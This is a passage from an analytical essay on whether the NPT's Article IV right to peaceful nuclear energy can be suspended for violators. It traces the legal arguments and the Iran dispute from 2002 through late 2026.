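Other documents keep the original wording. UN Security Council resolution 2231, adopted in 2015, recalls the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", and the agenda for the 2026 review conference uses the same wording. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes both texts. Neither document is good evidence that states had abandoned the 1995 reading, because the Council stressed in the same passage that parties must comply fully with their obligations, and the agenda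 called for discussion of Article IV especially in its relationship to Article III.

A lawyer for an accused state could still object that the 1995 principles only describe what states "should" do, and that parties who want a new condition should amend the treaty. Amendment was never realistic because, according to Sokolski, it would need ratification by a majority of the parties, every nuclear-weapon state, and every member of the IAEA's governing board. Even if the objection succeeded, the state would keep its formal right but still be in breach of the treaty, because Article III is binding whether or not Article IV mentions it.

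### The case that violators lose protection

Ford (2005), a senior State Department official at the time, put the American case to that year's review conference in *NPT Article IV*. He argued that parties had accepted conditions when they joined, so Article IV does not protect a violator from the consequences, which could include measures that other states take "jointly or separately" against its nuclear programme.

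Ford also argued from the supplier's duties. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist or encourage anyone else to make a bomb, so a nuclear-weapon state that keeps supplying a country with a secret weapons programme risks breaking the treaty. This argument is stronger than the one from the conformity clause because it does not depend on how one reads Article IV. It is also narrower, since Article I applies only to nuclear-weapon states and would hardly justify refusing to supply a radiotherapy machine that nobody could use to make a weapon.

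Ford concluded more broadly that states not in compliance with Articles I, II or III should receive no Article IV benefits from other states or the IAEA. He did not explain why he added Article III to the conditions.

Zarate argues from the purpose of safeguards, which under Article III is exclusively to verify that a state keeps its promises under the treaty. If a state evades safeguards, no one can know whether it conforms to Article II. He infers that conforming to Articles I and II requires conforming to Article III, and that the treaty recognises the right only while a state complies fully with both its safeguards agreement and the treaty.

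Inferring a weapons program from concealment is reasonable but not conclusive, because a state that hides a plant from the IAEA may have no plan to build a bomb. But by hiding the plant, the state withholds the evidence others need to believe that, much as a company that turns away its auditors cannot expect investors to trust its accounts.

Zarate draws another condition from the words "without discrimination". The treaty's preamble promises all parties the *benefits* of peaceful nuclear technology, and he argues that a state can receive those benefits without having the technology. For example, other states could ban a state in breach of its safeguards from making nuclear fuel if they made fuel available to it another way. Elsewhere in the chapter he reserves such arrangements for states in full compliance, so it is unclear how much he thinks a violator should keep. Banning only fuel-making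 is easier to defend than withdrawing the benefits as well, as Ford would, because it stops the activity that causes alarm and leaves the reactors running.

Zarate also shares Sokolski's view that Article IV does not protect activities that inspectors cannot effectively safeguard. That reading would narrow the right for every state, so it does not help decide what should happen to a state that had the right and broke the rules.

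### Iran's reply

Iran's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a working paper for the review conference, asks the parties to stress that "no State party should be limited in exercising its rights" because of "allegations of non-compliance". This is a good argument where there is only an allegation. The accuser is often a rival of the accused, and may also be a supplier with commercial reasons to refuse a sale. If an accusation were enough to suspend the right, any powerful state could halt another's nuclear programme by announcing a suspicion.

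The 1995 principles support Iran on this. They direct parties with concerns about safeguards violations to take their evidence to the IAEA, which should investigate and draw conclusions. According to Pandey, the Non-Aligned group likewise emphasises that the IAEA alone is competent to verify compliance. The group's working paper for the 2026 conference also ties each state's freedom to choose its fuel policy to its "rights and obligations under the Treaty". On this view, the right has limits, and an impartial body has to apply them.

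Iran's other proposals are much harder to accept. Its 2024 paper would have parties end all restrictions on nuclear transfers to any party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. But a state can violate an agreement that is in force, as the IAEA found North Korea had done in 1993. The test would also exclude almost no one, since the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists only three non-nuclear-weapon parties that still lack such an agreement: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia.

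Iran's language became more absolute in 2026. In a working paper of 19 March, which Pandey quotes, it described the right as more than a privilege and said that states must uphold it "without any condition or discrimination". Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna went further in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026). It wanted the conference to declare that proliferation concerns may not restrict the right "in any way".

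That cannot be correct, because Article IV requires the right to be exercised "in conformity with Articles I and II". Iran's 2024 paper, Araghchi's speech and the mission's statement all invoke the inalienable right but omit this condition. At one point Araghchi says only that nobody may suspend the right *arbitrarily*, which perhaps allows suspension for good reasons and by a fair procedure, but he immediately goes on to reject any attempt to portray the right as revocable.

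The 2024 paper also calls for a total ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the NPT. This fits the view that access to technology is part of a bargain and belongs to states that have accepted its duties. But a government that holds this view has trouble explaining why a party that breaks those duties should lose nothing. Iran can answer that a party is entitled to the benefits until someone proves a violation, but that answer fails once there is a proper finding.

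Iran's mission adds that any measure hampering the right, even partly, "materially breaches the Treaty". That term comes from the general law of treaties, and it helps Iran's opponents at least as much as Iran. Under the Vienna Convention, a breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Hiding enrichment from inspectors would plausibly qualify. The other parties can respond to a material breach by unanimously suspending the treaty towards the violator, in whole or in part. A party specially affected by the breach can do the same in its own dealings with the violator. Nobody would want to suspend the whole NPT, since that might also release the violator from its promise not to acquire weapons, but suspending only the duty to facilitate exchange would not carry that risk.

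### Does intent decide what is peaceful?

Article IV also requires that the use be for "peaceful purposes". Jonas and Braunstein (2018) point out in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* that the NPT never defines the phrase. They think the negotiators settled on vague wording in Article IV so that governments on both sides could present it at home as a victory.

Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but they cannot directly observe a government's purpose. Ford proposed inferring it from conduct. His warning signs included undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies with forged documents, more security than a civilian plant needs, and safeguards violations too persistent to be mistakes. He also asked whether a programme made sense for peaceful purposes, or only for weapons.

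Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A country under sanctions may use front companies to buy parts for an ordinary reactor, and a country that fears air strikes has reason to bury its plants and guard them heavily. Together, the signs can justify an investigation, and a supplier would be foolish to ignore them. They are weaker as proof, particularly when the government assessing them already distrusts the country.

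The lawyer Eldon Greenberg proposed a test that relies less on suspicion. Zarate quotes it, as do Jonas and Braunstein. If an activity carries a great risk of proliferation, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be safeguarded with certainty, others should presume that it is for weapons. The state can rebut the presumption with evidence about costs and energy needs, which is more useful than a declaration of good faith. But the test would also count against states that have hidden nothing. Reprocessing often loses money, and inspectors have had trouble accounting for plutonium in Japan, so Japan might have to rebut the same presumption as a country that had deceived the IAEA for years.

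Jonas and Braunstein discuss a different problem, military uses of nuclear material that don't involve a nuclear explosion, such as fuel in submarine reactors and depleted uranium in armour-piercing shells. The United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive rather than non-military. Jonas and Braunstein recommend that it stop treating either use as peaceful.

If they are right, Article II does not forbid a submarine reactor, because it is not an explosive, and Article IV does not protect it, because it is not peaceful. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives. Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which China has strongly criticized, has made the question practical. On this reading, an activity can lack the protection of Article IV without violating the treaty. Other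 states may therefore be able to withdraw their cooperation from a suspicious enrichment plant without proving that it was meant for bombs.

The 1995 wording also makes intent less important than it first appears. Showing a breach of Article II requires evidence that the state was seeking a weapon, whereas showing a breach of Article III requires only evidence that it failed to declare a plant or material it was obliged to declare. Intent still matters to the severity of the response, because a state that made clerical mistakes deserves gentler treatment than one that hid a facility on purpose. But if the right depends on Article III, other states can justify a temporary suspension without proving intent.

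### Who decides?

The NPT does not name anyone to decide whether a party has broken it. It has no court and no clause on penalties. The parties could in theory decide at a review conference, but these conferences work by consensus, so the accused state can block any text. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reported that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran in the 2026 final document, Iran refused to accept it, and the conference agreed on nothing.

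Ford would leave much of the decision to individual suppliers. He argued that they should withhold help if they believe that a country is pursuing weapons or is not complying fully with its safeguards. This is defensible for a supplier's own exports, since Article IV doesn't entitle any state to a particular machine from a particular seller. A supplier can therefore refuse a sale without a finding of noncompliance.

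One state cannot suspend the right for everyone. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) reported that the United States argued at the 2026 conference that Iran's alleged noncompliance made it ineligible to hold office there. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates supported the argument. Even six states' belief that Iran broke the rules does not release the remaining parties from their duty to cooperate with it, or permit an attack. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) holds that unilateral military action without the Security Council's authorisation violates international law, and nothing in Article IV suggests otherwise.

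The IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of 35 governments, has a stronger claim to decide. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds noncompliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

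Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has been diverted to weapons. It does not have to prove that diversion took place. This suits the case of the hidden plant, because a state that conceals material usually makes that verification impossible.

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards obligations, according to VCDNP. A finding is more than an allegation, so Iran's best argument from 2024 no longer applies. Iran can still contest the finding on its merits. The Board's members are governments that vote with their interests in view, and its decision concerns the safeguards agreement, so it does not settle whether Iran breached Article II.

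The Statute also provides a precedent in nuclear diplomacy for suspending rights. If a member persistently violates the Statute or an agreement under it, the IAEA's General Conference can suspend it from "the exercise of the privileges and rights of membership" by a two-thirds majority, on the Board's recommendation. The UN Charter has a similar clause. Once the Security Council has taken enforcement action against a member, the General Assembly can suspend its rights and privileges on the Council's recommendation, and the Council can restore them. Governments that joined these organisations accepted that something called a right could still be suspended.

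Iran could reply that an organisation can take back only the rights it gave, such as those of membership in the IAEA or the United Nations, whereas the right to nuclear energy is inherent and existed before the NPT. Article 51 of the UN Charter is a good answer to this. It provides that nothing in the Charter shall impair the "inherent right" of self-defence, wording very close to the opening of Article IV, but only until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. The Charter's drafters evidently saw no contradiction in calling a right inherent and letting the Council's action limit its use.

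The Council also has much wider powers than the IAEA Board. If it determines that a threat to peace exists, it can order a state to stop enriching uranium and order all other states to stop supplying it, without first finding a breach of the NPT. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 of the Charter their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

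Article 103 of the UN Charter matters mainly to suppliers. The NPT obliges them to facilitate peaceful exchange, and an embargo would require them to stop, so they need to know which duty comes first. The state under sanctions faces no such conflict, because Article IV leaves it free to enrich uranium but does not oblige it to. It can obey an order to stop without breaching the treaty.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar clash in 1992. Libya claimed that an aviation treaty gave it the right to try two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing in its own courts, but the Security Council had ordered it to comply with demands for their surrender. The Court declined to protect Libya's claimed right while the case continued, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail under Article 103 of the UN Charter. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties ended the case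 before a final judgment, but it still makes it harder for a government to invoke a treaty right against a binding Council decision.

| Who decides | What it has to conclude | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier | That a sale would be too risky | Its own exports |
| The IAEA Board | That a state has broken its safeguards agreement, or that inspectors cannot rule out diversion | Assistance; with the General Conference, membership rights |
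| The UN Security Council | That there is a threat to peace | The state's own nuclear activities and other states' trade with it |

The UN Security Council has the clearest legal authority to make a state suspend enrichment, but that authority is perhaps also the hardest to defend as fair. The Council's five permanent members are the same five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and each can veto any such order against itself.

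### Losing the right or losing the use of it

The clauses in the Statute and the Charter suspend the *exercise* of rights. A suspended country remains a member and doesn't have to reapply when the suspension ends. The 1995 principles also refer to the exercise of the right to nuclear energy. Several Western governments likewise distinguished having a right from exercising it in a 2005 working paper, which Ford quotes in his chapter of Sokolski's volume. They observed that states may choose not to exercise all their rights.

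The Security Council seems to have treated Iran's right as suspended but not lost. Earlier resolutions, which resolution 2231 lists in its opening lines, had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. In the next paragraph of the text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, the Council recalls the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy. It doesn't say there that Iran had forfeited the right altogether, though that was an obvious place to do so.

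A state that has lost only the use of its right can resume once it meets the conditions that the suspending body set, while a state that has lost the right itself depends on others to grant it again, and they may ask for new concessions. A suspension can also cover only some nuclear activities. For example, the Council might stop a country's enrichment but leave its hospitals free to import medical isotopes, which would make little sense if the country had no right to nuclear energy at all.

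On this understanding, Ford is right that a violator cannot use Article IV to escape penalties. But a supplier's freedom to refuse a sale does not mean that any state it distrusts loses the article's benefits in general. Iran is right that an accusation does not suspend the right, but wrong to treat "inalienable" as if it meant "unconditional". The legal case for suspension is strongest when the IAEA has made a finding and the Security Council has then ordered the state to stop specific activities and stated the conditions for ending the order.

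Without those conditions, the distinction can exist in name only. Zarate quotes the Polish delegate to the treaty negotiations, who assured his colleagues in January 1968 that the right of all countries to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions was "not at stake", and that only the procedure and conditions remained to be settled. Yet the treaty's ban on making nuclear explosives has no end date. A government that has to stop enriching uranium until further notice could fairly ask how its position differs.

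## What happened when Iran claimed the right?

Since 2003, other governments have asked Iran to stop enriching uranium, then ordered it to, and finally bombed its plants. Iran has always maintained that enrichment is its right, yet it has agreed more than once to stop or limit it. The dispute is therefore the best available test of whether calling something a right affects what a state will accept.

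### The hidden programme

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group named two secret nuclear sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. After inspections, the IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, both in small amounts. The agency had no evidence at that point of a weapons programme, but it warned that after so much concealment it would need time to conclude that there wasn't one. Iran had hidden its fuel work from the IAEA for 18 years, according to *IAEA refers Iran to Security Council*, a 2005 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

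Iran used Article IV to explain its secrecy. American pressure had closed off open purchases (China, for example, dropped the sale of a uranium conversion plant in 1997), and Iran argued that a state denied its rights had to buy discreetly. This is a fair explanation of why Iran hid its purchases from suppliers, but it hardly justifies hiding nuclear material from inspectors, because Iran had to declare that material to the IAEA whatever the suppliers did.

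In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany, known as the EU-3, persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment during negotiations. In the Paris Agreement of November 2004 the EU-3 recognised Iran's rights under the NPT, exercised in conformity with its obligations. They also accepted that the suspension was a voluntary step to build confidence and not a legal duty, so Iran could suspend enrichment without conceding that anyone had the right to require it.

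The Paris Agreement did not settle whether Iran could keep enriching uranium. Iran was to provide "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. Anna Langenbach reports in a 2005 brief on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website that the EU-3 wanted Iran ultimately to abandon enrichment. Iran thought that inspections and limits on a working enrichment plant would be enough. In August 2005 the EU-3 offered fuel supplies and nuclear cooperation in return for a binding commitment not to make fuel. Iran rejected the offer and, about nine months after the agreement, restarted the plant that converts uranium into the gas used in centrifuges.

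On 24 September 2005 the IAEA Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" of its safeguards agreement amounted to noncompliance. Iran had breached its obligations to report nuclear material, its processing and its use, and to declare the facilities involved, according to Dawn's *Main points of IAEA resolution on Iran* (2005). The Board added that Iran's concealment had left others without confidence that its nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful, which raised questions for the Security Council.

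The Board had opened the same resolution by recalling the "inalienable right" in Article IV (IRNA, 2005). It therefore affirmed the right and found the breach in one document, but did not explain how the breach affected the right. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) focused on the procedure. The Board had voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005), and the ministry took the split as proof that "certain powers" had forced the decision through.

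### The Security Council's order

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and Iran began enriching uranium at Natanz soon afterwards. In July the Council adopted resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. Iran refused. The Council imposed sanctions in resolution 1737 that December and tightened them in three more rounds, the last in June 2010.

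The Council presented its order as a suspension. In resolution 1737 it promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran paused enrichment, and to end them once Iran had fully complied. China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also made Iran an offer, which the Council attached to resolution 1747 in 2007. They reaffirmed Iran's right to nuclear energy and offered to review the moratorium on enrichment once the IAEA had resolved its outstanding questions and international confidence had returned.

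That is most of what a defender of conditional rights would ask for. The weak point was "international confidence", because the governments that demanded the suspension would also decide when they felt confident. The EU-3's 2005 offer had given Iran some reason to suspect that they never would.

Iran answered that nobody could suspend an inalienable right. Javad Zarif, its ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that it was punishing a nation for exercising its rights. Iran had stopped its centrifuges in 2004, but voluntarily, at least on paper. Stopping them again in 2006 would have had the same physical effect, but obeying the Council would have conceded that others could order Iran to stop.

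But more than the language had changed. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had become president in August 2005 and took a harder line than his predecessor. Iran had also learned that a temporary halt was likely to lead to a demand for a permanent one. The sanctions that followed badly hurt Iran's economy but did not stop the programme. Iran was running a single cascade of 164 centrifuges in spring 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013.

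### What the deals called a right

In November 2013 Iran and the same six powers reached an interim deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013). Iran froze most of its programme for six months in return for limited sanctions relief. In the preamble the parties described a final agreement under which Iran would "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", in conformity with its obligations under the NPT. In the next sentence they provided for "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits", but avoided calling enrichment a right.

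Within hours, US Secretary of State John Kerry said that the document did not recognise a right to enrich, while President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that it did. The wording supported Kerry, because the document used the word "right" for nuclear energy and not for enrichment. Rouhani's reading also had support, since six powers that had ordered Iran to stop enriching now expected it to continue.

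Zarif, by then foreign minister, had made this easier a week earlier by saying that other states did not need to recognise Iran's right to enrich, because the right was inalienable and they had to respect it anyway. The word "inalienable" made Iran more flexible here, even though it is the most rigid word in Article IV, because a government that thinks it has a right regardless of recognition can accept a text that leaves that right out.

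The parties kept the formula almost unchanged in the final deal of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). In the text reproduced by Kearney (2015), successful implementation "will enable Iran to fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy", "in line with" its NPT obligations. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. After that, the other parties would treat its programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. All the parties also agreed that the deal set no precedent for other countries or for rights under the NPT, so neither side can fairly cite it as an interpretation of Article IV.

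In resolution 2231 the Security Council endorsed the deal and provided for its earlier demands to end. Iran had never obeyed the Council's order to suspend enrichment, and the Council now accepted limited enrichment.

Negotiators had handled a similar claim by North Korea more cautiously, acknowledging that it claimed a right without agreeing that it had one. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. In September 2005, five days before the IAEA Board's finding on Iran, it issued a joint statement with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States at the Six-Party Talks in Beijing. North Korea "stated that it has the right" to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The other five "expressed their respect" and agreed to discuss supplying a light-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, at "an appropriate time".

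The next day, North Korea announced that it would not disarm until it had the reactor. The United States held that the appropriate time would come only after disarmament. A dispute over American financial measures against a bank that handled North Korean money probably damaged the agreement as much as this disagreement did. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

| Agreement | What the other parties recognised | What they left vague | What followed |
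|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement with Iran, 2004 | Iran's rights under the NPT, exercised in conformity with its obligations | What would count as an "objective guarantee" | Iran resumed uranium conversion after about nine months |
| Six-Party statement with North Korea, 2005 | Only that North Korea claims a right | When to discuss the reactor | Dispute the next day, nuclear test a year later |
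| *Joint Plan of Action*, 2013 | Iran's right to nuclear energy, in conformity with its obligations | Whether the right includes enrichment | Both sides largely kept to it until the JCPOA replaced it |
| JCPOA, 2015 | The same right, and equal treatment once the limits expire | Whether the right includes enrichment | Iran kept to the main limits, and the United States left in 2018 |

All four agreements were vague about whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. The two later ones set exact limits on enrichment levels, stocks and centrifuges that inspectors could check, so the parties could agree on what Iran had to do while still disputing the right. In 2004 and 2005 the negotiators also left the next practical step vague, and both agreements failed at that step.

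### From the American withdrawal to the strikes

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. One of his main complaints was that the limits expired, which was also the critics' strongest objection to the deal. Iran would have wanted expiry dates in any case, but the language of rights that had made the deal possible also made them hard to refuse. If Iran had the same right as every other party, the others could justify a period of probation but would struggle to justify a permanent restriction.

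Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. It reached 60 per cent enrichment in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz. Iran justified these steps mainly by citing the deal itself, which let a party stop meeting its commitments if others reimposed sanctions. It relied less on Article IV, which sets no ceiling on enrichment, so Iran could say that exceeding a JCPOA limit did not in itself break the NPT.

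Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had enough uranium at this level for ten nuclear weapons if it enriched the material further. That figure uses the IAEA yardstick given in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September 2026. Talks with the Trump administration had stalled in spring 2025 over an American demand that Iran give up all enrichment. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, dismissed the demand and said Iran was not waiting for anyone's permission.

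The IAEA Board's finding of 12 June 2025 concerned Iran's cooperation over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate fully since 2019, according to a report by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian in November 2026. A right to enrich did not answer that charge, because even on the broad reading of Article IV, Iran had to explain where the uranium traces had come from.

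Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day and continued until 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. Grossi told the Board that armed attacks on nuclear facilities used for peaceful purposes violate the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute. The two governments used force when the procedure for dealing with a violation had barely begun, and the Board had not yet reported its finding to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, points out that the Board put off that step in September and November 2025 and again in March 2026.

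On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran denied that anyone could suspend its right to peaceful nuclear technology, yet it was suspending its own duty to cooperate with inspectors. It had reason to be wary, since information about surviving material and equipment could help an enemy choose targets. But the right depends on the programme being peaceful, and the law left the IAEA unable to check that it was.

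Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025. By then Britain, France and Germany had started the process for restoring UN sanctions under resolution 2231. The Security Council had designed this "snapback" so that a veto could not stop it. If a party to the JCPOA complained of serious non-performance, the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. The sanctions returned on 27 September, along with the old demand to suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China said that the Europeans had no standing to use the procedure and treated the restored resolutions as void. On 20 November the IAEA Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stocks, and Iran declared the same day that the Cairo agreement was no longer in force.

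### The war and the review conference

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Khamenei, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Trump said the war was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon.

A month later, according to *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026), the Iranian politician Malek Shariati introduced a bill to leave the NPT, titled "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation". The title is odd for a bill to leave the treaty that protects those rights, unless one believes, as Iran's government does, that the rights existed before the treaty. Parliament had stopped meeting in person because of the war. Meanwhile, Iran sent five working papers to the NPT review conference, which suggests that it still saw some use in the treaty.

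The conference opened in New York on 27 April. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, produced successive drafts of a final document, none of which was adopted. Arms Control Today reported that an earlier version condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. Viet's final draft omitted the condemnation but stated in paragraph 15 that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Many governments had also wanted to express concern about the IAEA Board's finding of noncompliance.

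On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus. He had not put the document forward for adoption and said that no single state had blocked it. He said several sections had caused difficulties, but paragraph 15 was "a very important reason" for the failure. The news agency AP reported that in their closing speeches the United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator", and Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to legitimise unlawful attacks.

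Iran can hardly have objected to the promise itself. It had reaffirmed in the 2013 *Joint Plan of Action* that it would never seek or develop nuclear weapons, and repeated this in the 2015 JCPOA in almost the words of paragraph 15. But Iran made those earlier promises itself, as part of an exchange, whereas in 2026 other parties would have singled Iran out without mentioning the attacks on its facilities. The conference broke down over who should take the blame, which had little to do with Article IV. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes the result as a deadlock over a single regional issue, like those at the 2015 and 2022 conferences.

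Iran and the United States reached a brief agreement the next month. On 12 June, IRNA said Iran would press for any final deal to include its right to enrich, according to The Times of Israel's *Tehran will insist on right to enrich uranium in nuclear talks* (2026). The memorandum that followed did not mention such a right. Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US* prints the version an American official read to reporters. In that version, Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to dispose of Iran's enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision, and to discuss enrichment and other matters related to Iran's "nuclear needs".

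The word "needs" is less favorable to Iran than "right". Others can measure a need and meet it with imported fuel, whereas a state can exercise a right without showing that it needs to. Still, the memorandum was only an outline for later talks, where Iran presumably expected to raise the right again. News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026) reported the memorandum as signed. The talks were to last 60 days, but fighting resumed after 15.

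On 9 September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council, its first such report in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's ambassador in Vienna called the resolution a political tool. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could veto any penalty. By then the noncompliance finding was 15 months old, and the uranium the Council might have acted on was under rubble or in places unknown to the inspectors.

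### Where the dispute stood at the end of November 2026

Neither inspections nor negotiations had resumed properly. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, in September. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that all declared material remained in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This did not prove that Iran had diverted any. Grossi had also said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities.

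Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The two governments were further apart on enrichment than they had been in 2015. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, a report by the Indian outlet Republic World based on a single unnamed source. Other media reports described a proposal by Qatar and Pakistan to cap enrichment at 3.67 per cent, the limit in the JCPOA. An Iranian spokesman denied that any nuclear details were under discussion, according to *Iran Has Not Been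 Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Iranian officials had also ruled out sending the uranium abroad, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported on 11 November. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi repeated this on 20 November but thought "a fair solution" was possible, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026). By late November he said the June memorandum was no longer under consideration, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*.

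On 29 November Araghchi said there was nothing new in the negotiations. ANI's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US* lists Iranian demands concerning the American naval blockade, sanctions, frozen funds and a formal end to the war. They do not include recognition of a right to enrich, though Iran had said it would discuss its nuclear programme only after the war. According to Sky News Arabia, Trump said that if the United States acted again, it would hit the underground site at Pickaxe Mountain.

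### How much did the word matter?

One can reasonably argue that claiming a right hardened Iran's position. Iran suspended enrichment voluntarily in 2004 but refused when it was ordered to do so in 2006. Its leaders have told the public for over twenty years that enrichment is an inalienable right, so giving it up would damage them politically.

Iran's claim to a right to enrich did not prevent it from suspending enrichment in 2003 or accepting strict limits in 2015, but it has never accepted a permanent end to enrichment. This refusal could come from a belief that enrichment is a right, from the money Iran had spent on the plants, or from a wish to keep the option of a bomb. Iran's public statements can't distinguish these motives, because a government protecting its investment or its option of a bomb would also talk about its rights.

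There is better evidence that the language helped the two sides compromise, though it comes mostly from one negotiation. In 2013 Kerry and Rouhani could each defend the same document at home because it mentioned a right without defining it. This ambiguity helped only because the United States was already willing to accept some enrichment. In late 2026 it reportedly was not, and no wording can reconcile allowing some centrifuges with allowing none. The June 2026 memorandum also suggests that negotiators can manage without the word "right", at least while they are postponing the most difficult issues.

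Much of this record seems to support Goodman's view that arguments over the right are pointless, and a sceptic would say that power and security decided everything important. The United States left the JCPOA while Iran was complying. Israel and the United States bombed Iran before the Board had reported it to the Security Council, and vetoes then made the report largely symbolic. Goodman's view explains the terms of the agreements less well. American and European negotiators did not want to help Iran claim a right, yet they put one into the texts of 2004, 2013 and 2015, presumably because Iran would not have signed otherwise. In 2015 they also accepted that Iran would eventually be treated like everyone else.

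Power and fear seem to have decided whether there was a deal or a war. The language of rights affected what a deal could contain, in particular by making it very hard for Iran to sign a permanent and explicit renunciation of enrichment. This effect was modest, and a different American president in 2018 would probably have mattered more than different wording in the 1968 treaty.

Iran's case alone cannot show whether calling peaceful nuclear energy a right affected the outcome, because we cannot observe what would have happened under a treaty that called it a privilege. Comparing Iran with other NPT parties offers a partial check. Article IV is the same for all of them, so it cannot by itself explain why they fared differently. Brazil insists on its right to enrich uranium, does so under safeguards and has faced no UN sanctions. Libya had the same right and gave up its secret centrifuges in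 2003. Iran's anger is also poor evidence of how other developing countries saw its penalties, since any accused government has a strong incentive to call its punishment unjust.

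## Have developing countries rejected penalties on nuclear access?

Iran was bound to object to its own punishment, so the reactions of other developing countries, most of which had no enrichment plants at stake, are better evidence. Their joint statements give some support to the common claim that they took Iran's side on principle, but their votes give it much less. According to this claim, Article IV gives every party an inalienable right, so when suppliers or the Security Council cut off nuclear technology, the Global South sees powerful countries taking back what the treaty promised.

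### What the Non-Aligned group rejects and accepts

Indonesia spoke at the NPT review conference on 4 May 2026 for the treaty's parties in the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members. In its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the movement objected to export-control regimes that exclude developing countries and to "unilateral, politically motivated restrictions" on nuclear trade. The first objection fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Brockmann (2025) describes as informal and voluntary.

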